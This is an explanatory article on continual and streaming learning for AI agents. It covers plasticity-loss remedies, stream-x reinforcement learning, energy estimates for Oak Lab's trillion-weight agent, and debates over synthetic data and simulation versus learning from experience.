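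Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-100, adding classes in stages. No method worked particularly well until they changed how layer normalization stored its weights. After that, resetting individual weights worked best but didn't solve the problem completely. Continual backpropagation and ReDo, a related method that resets inactive units, also helped, but training with them was not always stable. This is the published test closest to a language model, and it gives Oak Lab a reason to revise continual backpropagation before scaling it up.

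Some evidence hints that remedies of this kind could help language models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Springer and others, in which longer pre-training sometimes made language models worse at fine-tuning. They also cite work by Verwimp and others in which shrink and perturb made pretrained models learn twice as fast during fine-tuning. Neither result involves a long series of tasks, so they cover only the first step of continual learning.

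In reinforcement learning, continual backpropagation has had mixed results. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) added it to TD3, a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots. On a set of robot tasks, the combination generally did no better than TD3 alone. The paper suggests that instability, rather than loss of plasticity, held these agents back. This doesn't contradict the ant experiment, in which the ordinary algorithm plainly failed, but it means that new units won't always help a learning robot.

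Removing inactive units isn't always enough either. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), agents that used ReDo had almost no inactive units, yet some still showed another symptom of plasticity loss on MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. Dohare and colleagues had also found in a preliminary test that the ant performed worse with ReDo than with L2 alone.

The choice of remedy depends on the network. For small networks, L2 Init is about as good as continual backpropagation and easier to set up. Continual backpropagation has passed the longest tests on networks of around 10 million weights. In networks with layer normalization, resetting single weights looks safer. Nobody has shown that any of these methods would keep a large language model learning for thousands of tasks.

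### What happens to old knowledge

Dohare and colleagues stated that continual backpropagation in its current form "does not tackle the forgetting problem". Its utility formula measures only a unit's importance for current data. Their tests couldn't have revealed much forgetting, since pairs of ImageNet classes rarely recurred and the CIFAR-100 network kept training on its old classes.

Sequoia's summary of the interview presents continual backpropagation as a remedy for forgetting. Similarly, *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (2025) describes it as an algorithm designed specifically to reduce catastrophic forgetting.

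Replacing units can destroy knowledge that ordinary training would preserve. If 50 units in one layer of a language model respond only to questions about tax, and the model is trained on other tasks all summer, gradient steps leave those inactive units unchanged.

Under continual backpropagation, the tax units' utility would halve every 69 updates. After 1,000 updates it would be less than a ten-thousandth of its original value, and the units would be among the first replaced. At the CIFAR-100 settings, with one replacement every 200 updates, all 50 could be replaced within about 10,000 updates. At the ImageNet rate and layer size, it could take fewer than 1,400. The maturity threshold wouldn't protect them, because it covers only young units. Self-normalized resets would also reset them if they had been active all winter, because a summer of inactivity would be far longer than their usual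 gaps between activations.

Künzel, Jaziri and Ramesh (2025), in *A Simple Baseline for Stable and Plastic Neural Networks*, tested retention directly. They trained a small network on ImageNet pairs and saved its output weights after each task so they could later test it on earlier pairs. With continual backpropagation, the network stayed accurate on the last ten tasks but catastrophically forgot older ones. The algorithm alone therefore didn't prevent forgetting, though this doesn't prove that the replacements caused it, because ordinary gradient steps also overwrite old knowledge.

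Künzel and colleagues' own method tries to keep old features rather than replace them. It makes smaller corrections to the network's early layers as the number of tasks grows, and uses a modified unit that still learns when its weighted sum is far below 0. A network trained this way learned new tasks about as well as one trained with continual backpropagation, and it got better at retaining recent tasks as training went on. The method relies on early features remaining useful, which is reasonable for photographs but less so for an agent whose surroundings change completely.

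New units could still help retention indirectly. A network with spare units may be able to learn something new while changing its heavily used units less. Lyle and colleagues also found that in networks that had lost plasticity, correcting one answer disturbed many others, so a network with more varied units might disturb fewer answers with each correction. This is the most favourable reading of Sutton's proposal, but new units would help retain only knowledge that the replacement rule doesn't delete.

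Remedies for forgetting can fail to preserve plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) pulls weights towards their values after earlier tasks to preserve what the network learned. *NeuMoSync* (2026) found that EWC suffered a significant loss of plasticity, and added L2 Init, which pulls weights towards their starting values, to make the comparison fairer. The two methods conflict whenever a weight's starting value differs from the value an old task needs.

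An algorithm by Elsayed and Mahmood, described in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024), tries to deal with both problems in one rule. Mahmood is also one of the authors of the *Nature* paper. The algorithm gives every weight a utility between 0 and 1, based on how much the error would grow without it, and then makes this update:

new weight = old weight − step size × (gradient + random noise) × (1 − utility)

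A weight with a utility of 0.9 moves only a tenth as far as one with a utility of 0, so useful weights stay nearly fixed while useless ones receive the full correction and all the noise. In tests with hundreds of task changes, Elsayed and Mahmood found that their method kept improving while many others declined. Their method is closer than continual backpropagation to the cure Sutton described, since it protects some weights and renews others. But it too estimates utility from recent examples, so its estimate for the tax units could become inaccurate over a long summer.

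Sutton's plan to combine new units with learned step sizes also has this difficulty. A tiny step size protects a weight from gradient steps, but replacing the unit overwrites the weight regardless of its step size. The two parts would have to be coordinated, for example by treating tiny step sizes as a sign that a unit is worth keeping and by giving new units larger ones.

Dohare and colleagues suggest a long-term measure of utility that would reflect which units were useful in the past. The simplest version would change the 0.99 in the formula to 0.99999, so that utility halved every 69,000 updates instead of every 69. The tax units would then survive much longer, but so would dead units that would never be useful again, because both kinds give the same output while they are silent.

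## Learning from a single stream of experience, and what it would cost

Cursor's engineers can average each update over thousands of programmers, but an assistant that works for one person can learn only from what that person does, one event at a time. Javed told Sequoia Capital's hosts that most uses are like the second case, and he wants models that can learn from them anyway.

Streaming learning is the strictest form of learning from a single stream of experience. The system learns from each experience once, as it arrives, and then discards it. Cole (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that Oak Lab's website describes algorithms that learn without storing or replaying data, which should reduce the computing power and energy they need. The evidence on whether this can work comes mainly from reinforcement learning in video games and simulated robots.

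### Why deep reinforcement learning stores its past

Early reinforcement learning algorithms learned from a stream, usually with a linear network or a single trainable layer on top of fixed features. When researchers moved to deep networks, they added a replay buffer, a store of past experiences from which the training program draws a random batch for each update.

Mahmood's lecture *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the idea to 1987, when Hinton and Plaut retrained a network on old examples to "deblur old memories". Two years later, McCloskey and Cohen tried the same remedy in their original paper on catastrophic forgetting. Lin applied it to reinforcement learning in 1992 and found that it helped a program learn sooner which of its earlier actions had led to a reward.

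Replay also makes updates steadier. A courier who spends the morning in the hills gets a long run of similar examples that all push the weights in the same direction. A random sample from the past month includes both hills and city, like the mixed batch of parcels. Averaging over the sample cancels some of the noise. Graphics processors also handle a batch almost as easily as a single example.

Storing past experiences and learning from them in batches takes memory and time. DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, typically keeps a million experiences in a buffer. At 84 by 84 pixels and one byte per pixel, a million frames take up 7 gigabytes. Mahmood points out that a simulator can pause while the program updates, but the real world can't. If a robot has to act every 40 milliseconds, a small on-board computer that is still working through a batch will miss the deadline.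 But simply shrinking the buffer had what he calls a "catastrophic effect" on learning.

Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, named this failure the "stream barrier" and attributed it mostly to unstable updates. Gradients from single examples differ greatly in size and direction, so a step size that suits one example can be far too large for the next. In tests for a 2026 revision of the paper, a plain streaming algorithm diverged (its numbers grew out of control) on 35 of 50 control tasks, even with the best of 30 settings for each task.

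### Learning a prediction from the next prediction

Streaming methods depend on temporal-difference learning, in which a system corrects each prediction using the one that follows it. Suppose a delivery robot always goes from the depot over a bridge to a customer's door, where it earns $8. At each place it predicts how much it will still earn. As it moves on, it calculates

error = reward + γ × next prediction − current prediction

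and adds the error times the step size to the current prediction. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, but here it is 1. With a step size of 0.5 and one weight for each place, the predictions develop like this:

| | Depot | Bridge | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| After trip 1 | $0 | $0 | $4 |
| After trip 2 | $0 | $2 | $6 |
| After trip 3 | $1 | $4 | $7 |

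The robot never has to remember its route, but the prediction at the depot takes three trips to change. On a route of a thousand steps, that would take a thousand trips. A replay buffer solves this by going over the same trip again. If the robot stored its first trip and replayed it twice, its predictions would match the bottom row of the table after one delivery, which is the speed-up Lin noticed.

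An eligibility trace speeds learning up without storing the trip. It is one extra number per weight, which records how much that weight has contributed to recent predictions:

new trace = γ × λ × old trace + gradient of the current prediction

With one weight per place, the gradient is 1 for the robot's current place and 0 for the others. If λ is 0.8, the traces when the robot gets paid are 0.64 for the depot, 0.8 for the bridge and 1 for the door. The program multiplies the error of 8 by the step size and by each trace, so the three predictions rise to $2.56, $3.20 and $4 after one trip.

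However, traces make deep networks more unstable. Successive similar gradients add up, and at λ = 0.8 a trace can grow to five times the size of a single gradient. A large error then moves the weights five times as far as it would without the trace.

### The stream-x recipe

Elsayed and colleagues combined traces with four other measures and called the resulting algorithms stream-x:

- **Sparse starting weights.** The program sets 90% of the weights to 0 at the start, so that learning from one input disturbs fewer of the weights that different inputs use.
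- **Layer normalization.** It keeps the sums inside each layer on a constant scale while the weights change.
- **Scaled data.** The program divides inputs and rewards by their typical spread, which it tracks with running averages.
- **A limit on each update.** The program shrinks the step size whenever an update threatens to overshoot.

To decide when an update is too large, they use nearly the same measure as SwiftTD, the share of the error that one update removes. In a deep network, measuring this share exactly means running the network again after the update, possibly several times, so Elsayed and colleagues derived a cheaper and more cautious rule:

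step size = the smaller of α and 1 ÷ (κ × max(|error|, 1) × sum of |traces|)

Here α is the starting step size, usually 1, and κ is 2 for predictions and 3 for actions. If the error is 4 and the traces add up to 100, the step size for predictions falls to 1/800. The weights then move by a total of 4 × 100 ÷ 800 = 0.5. This total can never exceed 1/κ, whatever the error.

When the researchers removed one measure at a time, the limit mattered most. Agents that used a well-tuned Adam instead of the limit didn't improve at all, and neither did agents without scaled data. Agents without layer normalization did much worse, while those with ordinary starting weights only learned more slowly.

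The limit has a serious drawback for anyone who wants to build a large network, because all the weights share the same allowance. If a million weights contribute equally, each can move by half a millionth, and in Oak Lab's trillion-weight agent each could move by half a trillionth. In the 2026 revision, Elsayed and colleagues replaced the rule with one that treats every weight separately:

running maximum = the larger of 0.99995 × old maximum and |error × trace|

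change in weight = step size × error × trace ÷ running maximum

Dividing the gradient by a running maximum prevents any weight from moving further than the step size, however large the network is. RMSProp divides by a running average, so it can take a step about 32 times its nominal size when a big gradient follows a long quiet period. The running maximum rises as soon as the big gradient arrives, then takes nearly 14,000 steps to fall by half.

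### Results against batch methods

In the 2024 experiments, a streaming program beat DQN on nine Atari games and lost on six. Another streaming program learned to control simulated robots and needed less experience than PPO on three of the four tasks used to compare them. In a test lasting 20 million steps, it kept improving while PPO got worse on every task. On simulated dogs, it far outperformed both PPO and SAC, a standard algorithm with a large replay buffer.

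The revised study covers 58 games and 50 control tasks. Each score runs from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for the best result that any method in the comparison achieved on that task. These are the medians:

| | Atari games | Control tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Stream-x (Stream-SARSA and Stream-RAC) | 0.975 | 0.519 |
| Best other streaming method | 0.148 | 0.072 |
| Batch methods | 0.662 (DQN) | 1.000 (better of PPO and SAC on each task) |

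Stream-x's lead over the other streaming methods is impressive, especially because it used one group of settings for all the games and another for all the control tasks, while the other methods were tuned for each task. Its results against batch methods are less one-sided. DQN is more than ten years old, and researchers have since built much stronger batch programs. On control tasks, stream-x typically achieved about half of what the better of the two batch methods did, though nobody can know in advance which of those two will do better.

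Elsayed and colleagues conclude that streaming can be as efficient with experience as batch learning. Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing More from the Stream*, still call streaming "severely sample-inefficient" because it discards each experience after learning very little from it. Both descriptions are fair because the batch methods in these comparisons also need a great deal of data. Each Atari run lasted 200 million frames, or 39 days of continuous play at normal speed, which is longer than any user will spend teaching an assistant one task.

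Nilaksh and colleagues try to learn more from each frame. Besides learning which actions bring reward, their network predicts its own internal description of the next five moments, so it learns even when there is no reward. In a stream, successive corrections for this second task are nearly alike and can push the network too far in one direction. The training program therefore removes the part of each correction that repeats the recent average. The method improved two of their three streaming programs on most of the games they tested. The third, which used the overshooting limit of Elsayed and colleagues, needed a further change before it benefited. All three ran on a few ordinary processor cores. Nilaksh and colleagues allow a very small store of recent frames, however.

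### Choosing the size of the change first

Limiting each weight's movement doesn't limit the change in the network's answer, because small movements in many weights can add up. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, start from the answer instead. Sutton is one of the authors. They decide what fraction η of the error an update should remove, and then calculate the step size that will do it:

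step size = η ÷ sum of squared gradients

In the courier network, an express parcel has two gradients of 1, so the sum is 2. To remove half of an error of 3, the program uses a step size of 0.25, which raises both weights by 0.75 and the estimate by 1.5. For an ordinary parcel, the sum is 1, so the program uses a step size of 0.5 to remove half of the error. Engineers have used this rule for linear systems since the 1960s. It is only approximate in a deep network, but the approximation was good in these tests. On three simulated robots, the actual change in a prediction was between 88% and 107% of the intended change in nearly all updates.

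The same idea works for actions. The program chooses how much an update should change the probability of the action it just took, making the change proportional to how much better or worse the action turned out than expected.

On a simulated humanoid, the new method scored 6,227 points, compared with 4,920 for the 2024 version of stream-x. It also depended less on the other components. Without scaled rewards, it scored 5,534, while the older method fell to 1,011. Both did badly without scaled inputs. Sharifnassab and colleagues' method often matched batch methods, and they calculate that one SAC update takes more than 100 times as much computation as one of theirs.

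They also describe a problem directly related to forgetting. When the gradient for the current example is small, the rule sets a large step size, and the update may greatly change the network's answers in other situations. A safeguard they tried made no difference on their benchmarks. They suggest adding Sutton's learned step sizes, which shrink when recent updates have done harm. But as the run of express parcels showed, such an algorithm can detect harm only when an old situation comes back.

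### Robots that adapt as they go

Stored experience can hurt an agent when the world changes. Elsayed and colleagues put a simulated ant on a floor whose friction switched between a high and a low value every 2 million steps. The streaming agent recovered after each switch and did better each time a friction level returned. SAC didn't do this with any buffer size tested, from one experience to a million. This is the only one of these experiments in which old conditions came back. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the agent remembered, because it could practise on the old floor again before its score recovered.

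The Yale study *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* is closer to what a company might do. The researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO, then switched to streaming updates and changed the conditions. When one leg stopped responding, the robot's success rate was 6% without further learning, 97% with the best version of streaming updates, and 41% with continued PPO batch training. When the researchers moved the goal or made the floor slippery, the robot failed completely without further learning. Streaming raised its success rate to 85% and 68%, respectively, while batch training reached 6% or less.

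Those are peak scores, each the best of about 150 evaluations during training. Over the whole period, the same streaming versions averaged 75%, 44% and 28%. Results for robots that handle objects were worse. An arm that had to push a cube to a new place peaked at 78% and then fell back to around 20%. A humanoid with stiff joints moved a box successfully in at most 25% of attempts, compared with 8% before it adapted.

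Javed doubts that anyone can take an existing model and just start updating it. It worked for these small networks, at least when the task was walking, although the version that did best on two of the three tests had layer normalization from the beginning. The study measured only how well the robots learned the new situation, not whether they could still walk normally afterwards. The adaptation phase lasted 1.5 million steps, which at one step every 40 milliseconds would take a real robot with a broken leg almost 17 hours of practice, though it might partly recover much sooner.

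Streaming has also worked outside simulation. According to the Yale researchers, Vasan and colleagues used it to train real robots from scratch, including an arm that learned to reach for targets and a Roomba that learned to navigate. For the 2026 revision, Elsayed and colleagues trained an eight-jointed robot with a camera to follow a given heading, using a large vision network with frozen weights to process the images. They also ran the simulation, the game and the learning program for Pong on a single circuit board 4.5 centimetres long. The network had 4,539 weights, and everything the program had to keep between steps fitted into about 70 kilobytes. A replay buffer of a million frames, even at 32 by 32 pixels, would have needed a gigabyte.

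### Learning what to remember

A streaming learner still needs some memory of what just happened. Elsayed and colleagues usually supplied it by hand. Their Atari programs receive the last four frames together. In another experiment, a network learned to predict an electrical transformer's oil temperature over the next day or so from 70,080 readings taken over two years. The researchers designed running averages of past readings to give the network its history.

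A recurrent network can learn for itself what to remember. It passes a state from each moment to the next, so a weight affects later outputs through every state in between. The usual way to train such a network is to store the sequence and send corrections backwards through it, which breaks the rule against storing experience. Real-time recurrent learning, which Williams and Zipser published in 1989, carries the necessary information forward instead. For a network with one unit and one weight, w, it works like this:

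new state = w × old state + input

new derivative = old state + w × old derivative

The derivative measures how much the state would change if w had been slightly larger all along. If w is 0.5 and the state and derivative both start at 0, then after inputs of 2, 0 and 0, the state is 0.5 and the derivative is 2. Going back through the whole sequence would give the same derivative, but updating it at each step needs only one extra number.

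The memory and computation required grow quickly with the size of the network. In a fully connected network of n units, each of roughly n² weights can affect every unit, so the program has to store about n³ derivatives and do about n⁴ multiplications to update them at each step. For 1,000 units, that is a billion derivatives and a trillion multiplications.

In research published in 2023, Javed, Sutton and others found two ways to make the computation grow only in proportion to the number of weights. One is to divide the network into separate columns whose memories don't affect one another, so that each weight influences only its own column. The other is to train the network in stages, freezing the units from earlier stages before adding more. Both calculate exact gradients, but they limit what the network can represent. The second also conflicts with the objection to frozen weights, though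 the network can keep adding new units.

Elsayed and colleagues list this research among the methods they would like to combine with stream-x. None of their reported experiments does so.

### The distance to a language model

The stream-x network for Atari has about 180,000 weights, and the part of the camera robot's network that chose its actions has roughly half a million that can learn. Llama 3 70B is about 400,000 times as large as the Atari network, and Oak Lab's intended agent would be more than 5 million times as large. Methods that work in small networks may fail at those sizes. The original overshooting limit, for example, worked very well at the smaller scale but would have almost stopped a large network from learning.

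None of these experiments trained a language model or updated one from a single user's conversations. Most of them also gave the learner a reward every few moments, while an office assistant may get no feedback on its advice for a week. An eligibility trace with λ at 0.8 fades to less than 1% of its initial value within about 20 steps, so it can't connect Monday's decision with Friday's result. A larger λ would make the trace last longer but make each update noisier.

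The entries that a transformer keeps for the tokens in its context already store experience in processed form. A strict streaming learner would have to compress all of that experience into a state of fixed size, and recurrent learning methods are still far from doing this as well as a transformer uses its context.

The experiments show that learning from one example at a time can be stable, which removes one objection to Javed's plan. They provide much less evidence about his original complaint, that an update on one sample damages what the model already knows.

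### A trillion weights on 20 watts

Oak Lab wants its trillion-parameter agent to run on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. When Alfred Lin raised the goal in the interview, Javed said it was impossible with current technology, and that just storing a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He thought it could become possible in five to ten years with the right algorithms.

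Sutton backed him up with Moore's law, saying that five to ten years would bring "two orders of magnitude". If efficiency doubles every 18 months,

improvement = 2^(years ÷ 1.5)

which is about 100-fold after ten years but only 10-fold after five. Sutton reasoned that a system that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20 in ten years, and that is correct if the doubling continues. In five years it would still need 200.

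The doubling time makes a large difference:

| Efficiency doubles every | Power after 5 years | Power after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 200 watts | 20 watts |
| 24 months | 350 watts | 63 watts |
| 30 months | 500 watts | 125 watts |

Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip. For decades energy efficiency improved at a similar pace, because smaller transistors also ran at lower voltages, but that link weakened in the 2000s. By most estimates, efficiency has since taken more than two years to double. Sutton's schedule is therefore optimistic unless better algorithms supply part of the improvement, which he and Javed are counting on.

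Javed's remark about storage is true only of some kinds of memory. A flash drive can hold a trillion bytes without power, but its cells wear out after some thousands of rewrites, so a system that updated them every second could wear them out within hours. A learning agent needs memory that it can rewrite constantly, and with that kind of memory, moving the numbers to and from the processor usually takes more energy than storing them.

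At one byte per weight, a trillion weights contain 8 trillion bits. To read them all once a second on 20 watts, a computer could use at most 2.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, even if arithmetic took no energy. At 4 picojoules per bit, a plausible figure for the fast memory next to an AI chip, reading all the weights once takes 32 joules, or 1.6 seconds at 20 watts. A language model that uses all its weights for each token would then produce about 37 tokens a minute, far slower than a person talks.

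Learning takes several times as much energy and time as prediction alone. With step-size optimization, the computer stores two extra numbers for every weight. It reads the weights once to make a prediction, then reads and writes back each weight and its two extra numbers to make the correction. Each update moves 7 trillion bytes, which takes 224 joules and 11 seconds if writing takes as much energy and time as reading.

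One byte per number is also too little for what Sutton has in mind. A byte has only 256 possible values, and the corrections to a weight with a tiny step size would be much smaller than the gap between adjacent values. The computer would usually round them to zero, leaving the weight unchanged. With four bytes per number, an update would take 45 seconds.

On the same assumptions, 2,000 watts would power about nine one-byte updates a second. Sutton's starting point is therefore not absurd for memory, but this estimate leaves out arithmetic, cooling and planning.

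Sparse use of the weights could help as much as ten years of Moore's law. If each step used only 1% of the weights, 20 watts would also be enough for about nine updates a second. Many large language models already use only a few per cent of their weights per token, by sending each token to a few specialised blocks. Learned step sizes work well with sparse use, because IDBD leaves all three of a weight's numbers unchanged when its input is 0. The sparse starting weights in stream-x don't provide this saving, because every weight can change later.

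Eligibility traces would reduce the gain. A weight's trace stays large enough to matter for about 20 steps after the weight has been active, and each new error during that time changes the weight. If every step used a different 1% of the weights, the computer would update about a fifth of them each time, and the rate would fall from nine updates a second to one every two seconds. Consecutive moments usually resemble each other, so the share would probably be smaller. Planning would add to the energy use. If an agent imagined 100 steps before each action, the predictions would take 32 joules in total, even if each used only 1% of the weights.

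A brain avoids most of these transfers because each synapse stores its strength where that strength is used. Engineers have built experimental chips that work the same way. If Oak Lab needs such hardware to reach its goal, it can't rely only on the steady improvement of ordinary computers.

The personal copies that Javed wants would use more energy per user, which becomes a problem long before power use gets down to 20 watts. A data centre can read a model's weights once and use them for many people's requests at the same time. With 100 users in a batch, the 32 joules for each reading work out to about a third of a joule per person. If every user has taught their own copy something different, the data centre has to read a separate trillion weights for each of them. Engram's adapters avoid most of that extra energy use because every team shares the same frozen model.

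## Whether synthetic data and simulation can stand in for experience

When real experience is scarce, developers can try to use synthetic data or simulation instead. Synthetic data are training examples that a program or another model produces. A simulation also responds to the learner's actions, and a simulated robot can fall a million times without breaking. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Huang asked whether synthetic data was the kind of general method using computation that the bitter lesson recommends. Sutton said no and called it "just a big mistake". Javed thinks synthetic data depends too much on human experts, while Sutton thinks no simulation can be enough like the world.

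### Who decides which data are good

Javed said he could easily write a program that generates synthetic data that would make a model worse. At present, people have to tell the good synthetic data from the bad. His example was a drone that finds its way by echolocation, like a bat. To make synthetic data for it, a company would have to hire people who already understood the problem, so the drone could learn only what they had worked out.

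Huang suggested that the loss curve, which tracks a model's error during training, could be used to choose between datasets instead. This works if the developer measures the error on the right examples. Suppose there are two synthetic datasets for the courier network with a single weight. One contains only $2 city parcels, so the network learns a price of $2. The other is half city parcels and half $6 hill parcels, so the network learns $4. On real city parcels, the first network has a squared error of 0 and the second has 4. On real hill parcels, the errors are 16 and 4. The loss identifies the better dataset for each kind of parcel, but somebody has to know where the courier will work to choose the right test. An agent that learns from its own deliveries is automatically tested on the right parcels.

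Javed then asked who would generate the data if all the engineers at OpenAI, Anthropic and the newer laboratories went on vacation. In programming, a model can do it. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a language model write programming problems and then solve them, while a computer ran the code to check the answers. For each problem it wrote, the model earned

reward = 1 − share of attempts that succeed (or 0 if none do)

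The model earned a reward of 0.9 for writing a problem that was solved in one attempt out of ten, and nothing for one that was solved in every attempt, so it learned to write problems at the edge of its ability. It did better in programming and mathematics than similar models that had practised on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. But it was a pre-trained language model, so its initial knowledge came from human writing.

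Sutton himself has praised a system of this kind, DeepMind's AlphaProof. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. So where a computer can check the answer, a model can produce more useful training data than any team of experts could.

No such checker exists for the echolocating drone, so Javed's objection is much stronger there. But he didn't mention the practical drawbacks of letting the drone learn by itself. The Yale study's four-legged robot practised for the equivalent of almost 17 hours. A drone with a 20-minute battery would need about 50 charges for that much practice, and it would crash often before it learned to fly.

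### A real drone from a simulated world

Sutton's objection would apply even if no people were involved. He said the program that generates the data will be a little program, so its world will be small and wrong, and the errors will matter. He doubted that anyone could get synthetic data on another person's thoughts, the friction and wear in a robot's motors, or how a drone interacts with its surroundings.

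Researchers have simulated drone flight closely enough to win real races. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann and colleagues trained a drone called Swift in a simulator for 100 million steps, which took less than an hour. As Sutton would expect, the simulator was wrong about some of the forces on the drone and some of the errors in its vision. The researchers flew the real drone briefly, measured the differences, added them to the simulator and continued the training. Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

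An inaccurate simulation can therefore be good enough, as long as its errors rarely change which action is best. The races also partly support Sutton and Javed. Human pilots could carry on after a crash if their drone still worked, and they coped better with changes in lighting. Swift had not trained for either situation. The researchers, rather than Swift, found and corrected the simulator's faults.

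Longer tasks are harder to simulate because errors accumulate. If a simulator has a chance e of going seriously wrong at each step, then

chance that it is still right after n steps = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 0.1%, the chance is 90% after 100 steps, 37% after 1,000 and less than 0.01% after 10,000. A racing drone avoids much of this trouble because it checks its real position many times a second. A simulated client who behaves realistically through six months of negotiations is much harder to build.

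### Self-driving cars

Huang's best counterexample was the newest self-driving companies. As she understood it, many of them train their systems mainly in simulation and then adjust them for real roads. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build those simulations. He was sure the engineers had repeatedly found gaps between simulation and reality and fixed them by hand, and he wanted the agent to do that itself. Sutton added that when the car actually drives, "something unexpected will happen".

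Waabi, a Toronto company that develops self-driving trucks, fits Huang's description. When it announced its simulator, Waabi World, in 2022, the company said that the software automatically builds virtual copies of real places, generates difficult situations, and lets the driving system learn from its mistakes without human intervention. If so, a company can automate much of the work that Javed assigns to engineers. But the software builds those copies from sensor recordings, so someone has to drive through the real places first.

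Researchers at Apple trained a driving program without any human driving data. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) let copies of the program drive among each other for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. The program then beat earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, including tests based on recorded traffic. However, all the tests were also simulations, and the program received the positions of other vehicles directly, whereas a real car has to work them out from its cameras and other sensors.

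Waymo, which carries passengers in driverless cars, relies on both simulation and real driving. Its 2025 article *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* describes a simulator in which the driving system practises, and an AI critic that picks out poor driving from real trips so that the system can learn from it. Waymo also writes that no amount of simulation can replace the experience its cars get from driving themselves. So Huang was right that simulation trains a car effectively, and Sutton was right that the car will still need to learn from the road. But the car doesn't have to learn while it drives, because Waymo can collect data on unexpected situations, train a new version and test it before release.

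### Silver's superlearner

David Silver shares Sutton's doubts about human data but wants to replace it with simulation. According to Physics World, he told an audience in Heidelberg that giving an AI the knowledge people already have "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to build a "superlearner", an agent that starts with no knowledge and discovers everything from motor skills to mathematics through its own actions. Huang and Lin say the plan involves no pre-training or imitation.

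Investors valued the company at $5 billion in April 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that by September it had hired six people it calls cofounders, four of them from Google DeepMind. In October, Silver told Huang that he expected strong evidence for his approach within a year and superintelligence within three, according to Sequoia Capital's notes on the interview.

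His best evidence is AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that learned Go from its rules alone. Its network looked at a position and estimated how good each move was and who would win. To choose a move, the program searched ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by those estimates. After each game, it adjusted the network to reduce

error = (result − predicted result)² − sum over moves of (search's share × log of network's probability)

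The first part improves the prediction of the winner. The second makes the network favour the moves the search preferred, so the next search starts with better guesses. The program began with random moves. After 36 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after three days it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

Huang and Lin credit the removal of human data with raising the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to over 5,000. That is too generous. AlphaGo Master used almost the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and DeepMind rated it at 4,858. The Lee Sedol version was at 3,739 and the final AlphaGo Zero at 5,185, so more than three quarters of the improvement had happened in a program that still used human data. The formula

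expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating difference ÷ 400))

gives AlphaGo Zero 87% against Master, and it actually won 89 games out of 100. So human games were unnecessary and may have held the program back a little, but better methods accounted for most of the gain.

AlphaZero also applied the approach to chess and the Japanese game of shogi. It played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, with 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games. Silver told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that a system building up its knowledge "completely from scratch" was almost the essence of creativity.

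These programs had a perfect simulator, because the rules of a board game determine exactly what each move does. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. At about 200 moves a game, its searches simulated about 1.6 trillion continuations, and the result of every move was correct. No one can provide an equally accurate simulator for the work of a robot or an office assistant.

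Human data was also harder to give up in a more complicated game. Three of Ineffable's new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaStar first learned from recordings of human players, and it did far worse without them in DeepMind's tests. StarCraft hides much of the map and offers an enormous choice of actions, so a program that starts by acting at random rarely finds a sensible strategy. Silver's company has to overcome that problem in worlds that are presumably more complex than StarCraft.

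Huang raised Sutton's objection with Silver in October. Sequoia's notes don't include Silver's answer, but another topic listed there, "Go: one agent is boring, two is infinite", suggests a good one. Sutton says the world is too big to model because it contains other agents, and a simulation can contain other agents too. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet the game has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and an improving opponent keeps posing new problems. A small program can therefore produce a world in which an agent never runs out of things to learn.

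That answers the complaint about size, but the simulated world also has to resemble ours. Simulated agents might rediscover arithmetic, because it is the same everywhere, but they could not rediscover the English word for bread or what a particular client dislikes, because those are accidents of history. A superlearner would have to learn these from people after it left the simulation. If its training had made it an extremely fast learner, that might take very little time, and simulation would then have prepared it for experience without replacing it.

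In their joint paper, Silver and Sutton were cautious about this step. They divided recent AI into eras of simulation and human data and a coming era of experience, and TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* notes that they placed AlphaGo in the first. They wrote that agents of that era had not progressed from closed problems with exact rewards to the open-ended problems of real life. Silver now has a billion dollars to attempt this, but nobody has yet trained a general-purpose agent this way.

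### Learning a model and planning with it

Sutton and Javed don't object to simulation itself. Javed told the hosts that agents should learn from simulators, "but simulators they make themselves". An agent that builds a model from its own experience can correct it whenever a prediction fails, whereas errors in a simulator built by engineers remain until the engineers notice them. Silver agreed in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, his paper with Sutton centres on models that let agents predict the consequences of their actions.

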